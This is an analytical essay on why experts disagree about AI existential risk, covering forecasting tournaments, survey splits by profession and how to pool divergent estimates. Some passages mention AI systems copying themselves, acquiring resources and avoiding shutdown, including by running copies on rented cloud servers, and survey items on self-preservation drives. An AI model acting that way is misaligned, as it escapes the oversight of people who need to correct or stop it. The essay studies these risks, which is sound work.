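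Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap that remained either. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned participants' view that AI is hard to control and that developers will have reasons to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

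Some of the disagreement could still come from the definition of existential catastrophe. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extinction was about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. The organisers had partly checked this by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, ten times the figure for existential catastrophe, but the two groups were still far apart, as the median concerned participant said 32%.

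### The search for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The organisers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something long before 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then spent up to ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on the four most promising. For each event, they estimated the chance that it would happen, c, and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did, p(yes). The organisers could then work out p(no), the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen, because a consistent forecaster's overall estimate is

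p = c × p(yes) + (1 − c) × p(no).

The question that did most to bring pairs of opponents together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The report illustrates this with a typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

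| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If the testers find the abilities, the gap between the two camps grows from 22.7 points to about 30. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the camps' forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a 22% chance that the testers find the abilities. The expected gap is therefore about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than it is now. On the project's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the expected reduction is about 5%.

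This figure is small partly because people who expect new evidence to lower their estimate should already have lowered it. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, average exactly the current 22.9%, so Yael should expect no narrowing. The calculation shows some expected narrowing only because it also gives weight to Blake, who thinks the alarming result less likely. A sceptic at 0.1% also can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A crux expected to close 5% of the gap could therefore still produce a large change if the unlikely result occurred. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the abilities.

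The two camps might also dispute whether the event had happened. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a model could "avoid being switched off" by running spare copies on servers rented from several cloud companies, or whether it would have to break into secure private computers, which is much harder.

Some answers would push the camps further apart. The short-run question that mattered most to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly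 treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than follow their peers to fit in. But if people learn mainly from those who already think like them, learning from peers can keep the members of each camp in agreement without bringing the camps closer.

Evidence can also fail to settle a dispute because people interpret it differently. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave a 2% chance. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, since it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said it would lower their estimate, for example because people would have to be controlling AI well to profit from it so much, and four said it would make no difference.

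### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause at least one of them. Medians for separate periods don't necessarily add up to the median for the whole period.

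| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group expects most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expect it to be spread over the whole period. Both groups gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, with a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

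How much closer the groups are depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Their final medians for existential catastrophe differ by a factor of 167. For the wider set of outcomes, the factor is about 5 before 2100 and 1.3 over the thousand years. In percentage points, the gap before 2100 is larger for the wider set, at 27 points instead of 20, and it shrinks to 10 only over the thousand years. Even then, at most about a quarter of the concerned participants were as hopeful as the median sceptic.

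Agreement about the year 3023 is of limited help to an agency that must set policy for the next decade. It does show that a sceptic's 0.1% risk estimate does not mean the sceptic believes AI is harmless. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### What 22 selected people cannot show

The organisers chose people from opposite ends of the debate, so the project isn't evidence that experts in general form two camps. Even among these participants, the two sides' final estimates almost overlapped, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues also found so much variety within each group that they doubt they were measuring only two sets of views.

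The selection also favoured people who are hard to persuade. The sceptics still had estimates below 1% after the tournament's four months of argument, and the organisers picked the concerned participants partly for how well they could argue their side. Experts with weaker views might change their estimates much more after the same 80 hours. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed in those two months without discussion.

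The forecasts behind the cruxes may be unreliable too, because people apparently find it hard to predict what will change their minds. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. If this happened, the median concerned participant's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to 37% in the ten-minute version, but fall to 17% in the hour-long version. Several concerned participants lowered their estimates because of new political attention to AI, although the group had not expected policy changes to affect its views much.

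Other fields have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, not a clear winner. The survey covered only people who had finished a project, so it probably overstates how well opponents work together.

### The accuracy check in 2025

The institute scored the 38 short-run tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. For example, the superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July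 2025.

Fast progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that powerful AI will take longer to build than its developers think. But it is poor evidence on the rest of the dispute, because both camps in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about whether such AI would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone and how well society would respond, and a mathematics contest does not test any of these.

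The absence of a catastrophe by 2025 doesn't settle the disagreement either. If we spread the AI experts' 3% risk of extinction evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of surviving the first three years is 99.9%. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is 99.99%. Both groups' forecasts made survival almost certain, so it gives us almost no reason to favour one over the other.

Skill at short-run forecasting may also not carry over to the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years. On some questions, experts' 25-year forecasts have beaten simple extrapolation, but they were much less accurate than short-term forecasts. Most of the 2023 project's questions will resolve in 2030, and the results may show which camp better understands near-term AI. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how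 much to trust that camp's estimate for 2100.

### Forecasts repeated in 2026

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, has begun asking the same people old questions again. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

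| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts, superforecasters by about twice as much, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81. Because both groups of forecasters moved in the same direction, new evidence about AI is a more likely cause of the change than one group persuading the other.

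About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so most of these large changes cancelled out in the averages. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, which suggests that more of them now agree on the centre. These figures cannot show whether a smaller camp remains at either end. The question is also about importance, not danger, so an expert who thinks AI will matter as much as agriculture may expect its effects to be very good.

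The next wave, in May and June 2026, did ask about danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a higher chance, 70%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% in 2022, but the figures don't form a trend because those experts were a different group and their forecast didn't assume any particular pace of progress.

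The next wave, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, focused on AI's benefits. The repeated forecasts therefore show two groups moving closer on how much AI will matter. The best evidence on whether opponents move closer on extinction is still the 2023 project, where their views barely converged.

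## Do employer and discipline explain the split?

In surveys so far, profession accounts for a small part of the disagreement about AI risk, except where one of the professions compared is AI safety research. If people who build AI for a living saw its risks very differently from economists or university researchers, a split that remained after months of argument could simply reflect who was on the panel.

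### What an explanation has to show

A subgroup consists of experts who share a known trait, such as an employer or a discipline, that was recorded separately from their answers. If subgroups explain a split, most people in one subgroup must answer near one peak and most people in another must answer near the other. Each subgroup's answers should then have a single peak. If the university researchers on a panel are divided between 1% and 50%, something other than working at a university divides them. The pattern should also recur in a new sample large enough to make chance an unlikely cause.

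Suppose five of the fictional agency's ten experts work at AI labs and five work at universities. Three of the lab experts answered 50% and two answered 1%, while one university expert answered 50% and four answered 1%. The median is 50% for the labs and 1% for the universities. A report that gave only these medians would make employer seem to explain the whole split, even though three of the ten experts gave the answer that was more common in the other group.

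The share of variance between subgroups is a better measure:

share = [n₁(m₁ − m)² + n₂(m₂ − m)² + …] / [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + …]

Here the n's are the sizes of the subgroups, m₁, m₂ and so on are their means, m is the mean of the whole panel, and the x's are the individual answers. The share is zero if all subgroups have the same mean, and one if the means differ but everyone within each subgroup gives the same answer. The agency's lab experts average 30.4% and its university experts 10.8%, so the share is 960/5,762, or 17%.

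Even 17% is unremarkable for a panel this small. If the agency assigned the labels "lab" and "university" at random, the share would average 11%, and a division at least as uneven as this one would occur 52% of the time. The average share from random labels is (number of subgroups − 1)/(number of experts − 1). For ten experts from four disciplines, the share would therefore average 33% even if discipline were unrelated to their answers.

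### Four professions on one panel

The largest comparison of professions comes from LEAP, whose experts are computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these professions on each forecast where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more AI progress. With six pairs and 68 forecasts, this made 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level.

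Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results on average. The excess of 12 is hard to interpret. The comparisons reuse the same people, often on the same question for several dates, so one unusual group of answers can produce several significant results. Murphy and colleagues consider the result similar to chance and conclude that it casts doubt on the popular belief that economists are sceptical of AI progress and that employees of AI companies are optimistic about it.

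They caution that each profession is only part of the panel, so the tests could miss small differences. With 76 computer scientists and 76 industry experts, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. A gap that size between two equal groups would account for only about 5% of the variance in their answers. A gap large enough to explain a split would be much easier to find. If 70% of the industry experts but only 30% of the computer scientists belonged to the high camp, the test would almost always detect the difference. The same panel showed significant differences between experts and superforecasters on about 30% of forecasts, although it had only 60 superforecasters.

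LEAP is therefore good evidence that these four professions don't form camps on its questions, which covered the capabilities, adoption and effects of AI but not how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity. The experts still disagreed widely, and their professions explain little of that disagreement. For example, a quarter of them gave a probability above 81% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave a probability below 30%.

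The industry group also includes many people from outside the companies at the centre of the debate. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the other 56 members' answers could hide a view specific to those companies.

### The panel and the lab leaders

The people who run the leading labs, however, publicly forecast faster progress than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues summarise those leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. They also asked panellists how the panel would describe AI progress at the end of 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario, which comes closest to the leaders' claims, and 28% to choose the "slow" one, in which AI stays near its 2025 level.

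The gap remained in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

This is weak evidence that employer shapes opinion, because the leaders are a small, non-random sample. They speak in public, often to investors, while the panellists answer a survey. They also choose their own definitions. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A chief executive could announce human-level AI years before a system met that standard. If working at an AI company were enough to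 produce the leaders' forecasts, LEAP's industry experts should have differed clearly from its economists, but they did not.

The leaders may still be closer to the truth. Murphy and colleagues note that in the institute's 2022 tournament, both the superforecasters and a small sample of experts significantly underestimated AI progress by 2025. An assessor shouldn't dismiss the leaders merely because the panel's professions agreed with one another, although those errors don't prove the leaders right.

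### Safety researchers and everyone else

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did find a large gap between professions. For this survey, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. The survey received 111 responses, or about 10%.

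Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean rating for five of them. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
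| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The means for academics and industry staff differ by no more than 0.43 points on any of the nine statements. The safety researchers differ from both groups on most statements, by as much as two points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

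But there were very few safety researchers. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, with 16.3% from industry and 66.3% from academia. Those percentages match 8, 14 and 57 people out of 86, but they don't match any whole numbers of people out of 111. All nine published means for the safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The means for the other two groups are consistent with ratings from 14 people in industry and 55 academics.

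With these numbers we can estimate how much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk lies between occupations. The mean of the three groups together is 3.17, so the variance between them is

[7 × (1.57 − 3.17)² + 55 × (3.27 − 3.17)² + 14 × (3.57 − 3.17)²] / 76 = 0.27.

The standard deviation of all the answers is 1.19, so the total variance is 1.42. Occupation accounts for about 19% of that variance (0.27/1.42). This figure is approximate because it relies on inferred group sizes, treats the five ratings as evenly spaced, and uses a standard deviation that includes a few respondents with other jobs. Without the safety researchers, the share drops to about 1%.

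Random labels would give a share of about 3% on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the 19%. It is still unclear whom the seven represent. If most came through one fellowship, they may have read the same papers and talked to the same people, and seven researchers from elsewhere might have answered differently.

The 19% also depends on how many people Field recruited from each occupation. If 55 safety researchers had answered instead of seven, with the same means and the same spread within each group, occupation would account for about 40% of the variance. An assessor can't apply either figure to the field as a whole without knowing how many safety researchers it contains.

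### Correlated beliefs and separate camps

Field describes two world views among the respondents. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field bases this division on a network of correlations, linking two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

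The network shows which statements tend to go together, not whether people fall into two groups. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, but adults don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. If two opinions each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.25, someone above the median on one has a 58% chance of being above the median on the other, compared with 50% if the opinions were unrelated. A stronger correlation would raise that percentage, but the answers could still have a single peak.

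Field's percentages also show substantial overlap between the world views. Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with one statement from each view. The two answers can be consistent, since an expert who thinks the risk is 5% could believe that people who say 99% overstate it and still want researchers to work on it.

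The published summary of answers to a single question can't settle the matter either. The two fictional distributions below both have 43% agreement, a mean of about 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.19, as do the real answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 12% | 17% | 28% | 31% | 12% |
| Two peaks | 5% | 35% | 17% | 28% | 15% |

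To test for camps, an analyst could combine each respondent's ratings into a score from "tool" to "agent", plot the scores and look for a gap in the middle. The analyst would then check whether the gap remained among academics alone.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

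Field's survey included a small test of whether reading about the dangers of advanced technology changes experts' opinions. Respondents rated a set of statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were about those dangers and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. A short text is a weak treatment, but the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had a much stronger one, lasting a median of 80 hours, and their opinions hardly changed either.

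### Lab researchers and university researchers

Field's industry group could include engineers at any company, so we can't tell from it what people at the leading labs think. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some people at those labs. They invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

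The main topic was whether AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading labs mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected large obstacles and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive.

There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab scientist argued that the change would be gradual. The groups are also too small for a firm comparison. If six of seven lab researchers and four of nine academics had seen a clear path, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Field and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't choose participants at random and that one person developed the categories for the answers.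 They used Claude, a model made by a leading lab, to sort participants' positions on the questions they charted.

A much larger survey found no such divide, though it asked a different question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London project that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. About 3% named a threat to human existence, and the share was similar in academia and industry. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Because the survey asked for people's main worry, it doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher who put the probability at 10% could still worry more about misinformation. The result still counts against the idea that industry and academia have very different priorities.

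The gaps are clearer on questions about the companies themselves. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found AI experts at colleges and universities much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), industry staff gave more permissive answers to a question about what AI companies should be allowed to do. Employer may therefore matter more for trust in AI companies than for forecasts about AI. An assessor should watch for this when a risk estimate depends on how carefully companies will behave.

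Employer can also be a proxy for location. Several of Field and colleagues' interviewees described researchers in China, Germany and the United Kingdom as more sceptical of explosive progress than people in Silicon Valley. A survey that compared Californian lab staff with European professors couldn't separate the effect of employer from that of location unless it also included professors in California and lab staff in Europe.

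### Four possible causes of a gap

If a large survey did find that lab researchers' and university researchers' answers clustered around different values, how an assessor should interpret the split would depend on its cause.

Lab researchers might have private information. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that people inside the labs had seen many arguments against fast progress turn out to be wrong. Labs also test models before outsiders can use them, and half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs not to share models that can do AI research. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected the best model at the end of the year to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back from general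 release.

If private information causes a gap, the gap should shrink once outsiders can test the same models, and the insiders' earlier forecasts should prove more accurate. The gap should also be widest on questions about near-term AI capabilities, because early access to a model is little help in judging how governments will respond to a crisis or whether a catastrophe could kill everyone. People who leave a lab should keep much of what they learned, at least for a while. The four former lab researchers in the interviews had mixed views on how clear the path was, but they are too few to test this.

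Financial interests could also produce a gap. Some interviewees pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do because they depend on investors. It's harder to say how financial interests would affect estimates of danger, since a company might play down a risk to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make its product seem powerful. Because this explanation fits either result, the survey can support it only if the analyst predicts a direction beforehand.

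Better evidence would come from comparing signed answers with anonymous ones, or employees who hold shares in their company with colleagues who don't. Academics have incentives too. Interview participants described a university culture that rewards criticism, and one said a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". If reputation keeps academics quiet, their estimates should also change when they answer anonymously.

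People may also choose employers that suit what they already believe. Interviewees at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to work there, and someone who considers AI harmless is unlikely to become a safety researcher. In such cases the opinion came before the job. To test this, researchers would have to survey students before they choose a career and again some years later. If those who later join labs already differed from the others at the start, selection explains at least part of the gap. If their views change only after they join, experience or incentives could be responsible.

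Groups of experts can be strongly selected for their views on risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation event for people who lead work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who shared their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer to a similar question, without a deadline, in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. At least half of that survey's respondents therefore gave a probability no higher than the lowest one shared from the summit.

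Kestin and Soares found an even higher median answer, in the 40–60% range, among the audience of a Harvard book talk about AI risk before the talk began. They attribute the difference from the AI researchers' 5% partly to self-selection, and also to differences in wording and answer format and to more than two years of AI progress.

Each of these samples covers only the people who attended. If an analyst merged the summit attendees' answers with those of ordinary AI researchers, the combined data could show a second peak, and membership of the safety community would seem to explain a split that came from how people were recruited. The attendees also disagreed among themselves, with answers ranging from 5% to 95% and a standard deviation of 24 points. Most answers were below 50%, with the largest group between 20% and 29%, but nine people gave at least 70%.

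Some of that variation probably comes from different definitions, which could also cause a gap between employers. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A survey can test for this by assigning definitions at random. If the gap appears only when people use their own definition, it comes from differences in how they define the terms.

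Defining one term may not ensure that respondents judge the same claim. Field gave everyone the same definition of AGI, yet the safety researchers still differed sharply from the rest. But the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated didn't specify who was overstating them. One respondent complained that some people assume warnings about catastrophe concern only language models like today's, so some respondents may have had a different warning in mind than the safety researchers did.

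### Searching for subgroups after the fact

An analyst who compares the camps by employer, discipline, country, age, gender and seniority until something matches may find a match by chance. If none of ten independent traits is related to the answers, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. With 20 traits, the chance is 64%. It is easy to write a convincing explanation afterwards for whichever trait passed.

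Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study recruited 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society. Comparing severity ratings between every pair of these four groups on all 24 risks would take 144 tests, of which about seven would be significant by chance. The study is less useful for comparing disciplines because experts rated only risks they knew about. An analyst therefore can't check whether specialists in misaligned AI, for example, consider it more dangerous than other people do.

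Some subgroups also match the camps because of how they are defined. An analyst could sort experts into "tool" and "agent" groups by their answers about AI goals and off switches, and then find that the groups disagree about catastrophe. That would relate one opinion to another without explaining why people hold either. The "safety researcher" category has nearly the same problem, because people often take the job partly because they are concerned about the risk.

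As with tests for a second peak, the analyst should choose the subgroups, the questions and the expected direction in advance. If the idea comes from the data, the analyst can search one half of the responses and test the result on the other, though both halves share any flaw in recruitment. A new sample is better. For instance, an analyst who noticed a gap between economists and AI specialists on LEAP could look for it among the 69 economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed.

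## What a lasting split tells a risk assessor

Suppose six of the fictional agency's ten experts still answer 1% and four still answer 50%, even after the agency has defined a catastrophe precisely, let them argue for months and shown them new evidence. The agency's next step depends on why they disagree. If the camps hold rival theories of how AI works, the agency can look for events that one theory makes more likely than the other, but such events won't settle a disagreement about values.

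### Four causes of a lasting split

Private information is a poor explanation for a split that has lasted this long. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) cites a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Real experts don't reason as perfectly as the theorem assumes, but if they still disagree after exchanging what they know, they probably started from different assumptions.

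Those assumptions may amount to rival models of how AI works, in which case experts' answers to several questions would form a pattern. Experts who think AI systems will remain tools would assign low probabilities to both a catastrophe and tests finding that AI systems resist being switched off. Experts who expect AI systems to pursue their own goals would assign higher probabilities to both. People with different models may also draw opposite conclusions from the same event, as participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did when they considered very fast economic growth.

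If the shared evidence is weak, estimates stay close to where each expert started. Signs of this are that experts give wide ranges around their best guesses, and that their estimates change when the agency rewords the question or asks again a month later. An expert who answers 1% but considers 30% plausible disagrees less than it seems with one who answers 50% but considers 10% plausible. Weak evidence alone would normally leave a wide spread of answers, because people start from many different places. It is therefore a better explanation for why two rival models survive than for why there are two.

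Even a carefully defined question can still be ambiguous. In that case, the camps agree on how likely particular scenarios are and disagree only about which ones count as catastrophes. To check for this, the agency could describe a dozen possible futures and ask every expert how likely each one is and whether it is a catastrophe. Suppose both camps give a 45% chance to a future in which AI systems run the economy and people can't take back control. If only the high camp counts that as a catastrophe, the experts hardly disagree about what will happen.

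Differences in values show up when experts who give the same probability recommend different policies. Two experts may both put the risk at 5%, but one wants expensive protection for the sake of future generations, while the other counts only people alive today. Values can also distort the probabilities themselves, for instance if an expert who favours strict rules picks a high figure to support them. To check for this, the agency could ask half the experts for a probability alone and the other half for a probability and a policy recommendation, if the panel is large enough. If the camps' probabilities are further apart in the second half, values are probably influencing the estimates.

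### Why ten experts may not be ten witnesses

Ten people who each saw a driver jump a red light give much better evidence than ten people who read about it in the same newspaper. If one report doubles the odds that the driver is guilty, ten independent reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while reports from ten readers of the same article together only double them.

Experts who rely on one model resemble the newspaper readers. Albert and colleagues developed a statistical method for such cases, which separates the variation between schools of thought from the variation between experts within a school and from each expert's error in stating a judgment. A simpler calculation with two kinds of error is enough to show the effect. Let each expert's estimate, in log-odds, be the truth plus an error that the whole school shares, with variance t², plus a personal error with variance s². The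 average of n experts from one school then has an error variance of

t² + s²/n.

Adding experts from the same school reduces the variance from their individual errors (s²) but not the variance from the error they share (t²). If t² and s² are both 1, one expert has an error variance of 2, and the average of ten experts from the same school has 1.1. The average of ten independent experts would have 0.2. Ten experts from one school are therefore about as informative as 1.8 independent experts (2/1.1). The average of two experts from different schools, with unrelated errors, has an error variance of 1, which makes it slightly more reliable than the average of the ten. The calculation assumes that each school is as likely to err upwards as downwards, which an assessor can't check for AI catastrophes.

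When experts do have separate evidence, their combined evidence can justify a conclusion they all reject. Mongin imagines an urn of black balls with a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a black ball answers 90%, because the other ball is probably black too. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%. If both people answer 10%, their average is 10%, but the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

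If the two people hear each other's answers, they can make the same inference and correct themselves. An agency should therefore let its experts exchange evidence before it pools their estimates. If a split has lasted, the experts have presumably already exchanged evidence, and the members of each camp are more likely to be repeating one line of reasoning than reporting separate discoveries.

### Should the experts meet in the middle?

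Philosophers debate what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) reviews the positions, beginning with David Christensen's example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45.

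Christensen takes the conciliatory view that both peers should become less confident, because neither can dismiss the other's answer by appealing to the disputed calculation. Adam Elga argues that each should consider the other equally likely to be right. Thomas Kelly at first defended a steadfast view, on which whoever judged the original evidence correctly may keep the same belief, because the peers' opposing opinions cancel out and leave only that evidence. Kelly later argued that people should weigh the original evidence together with what the disagreement suggests about their own reliability, and that sometimes they should barely change their minds. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, where the sensible conclusion is that the colleague isn't a peer.

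Each AI camp might like to use Lackey's example against the other, but neither has a claim as secure as arithmetic. The friends in the restaurant can check their answers with a calculator, while experts on AI catastrophe have no record of past cases to show who is a peer. Philosophers also disagree about whether the same evidence can support more than one reasonable answer. If it can, two experts could put the risk at 1% and 50% without either having made a mistake.

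Even on the conciliatory view, the friends should give $43 and $45 about equal credence rather than conclude that each person owes $44, which neither calculation supports. Likewise, an agency that trusted its two camps equally should divide its confidence equally between their models. Its overall probability of a catastrophe would be 25.5%, but it would still know that this figure averages two models that can't both be right.

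If all ten experts conciliated to 20.6%, they would look like a panel that had always agreed, and the agency could no longer see that there were two models. It could avoid this by asking each expert for two figures, one based on the expert's own reasoning and one that also accounts for the colleagues' opinions.

### One number, two numbers or a range

The best argument for pooling is that the agency can't avoid acting as if it had a probability. Suppose protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. An agency that wants the lowest expected cost should pay for protection only if the risk is above 10%. If it refuses to choose a number, it still has to decide whether to pay, and publishing a number at least lets critics see the basis for its decision.

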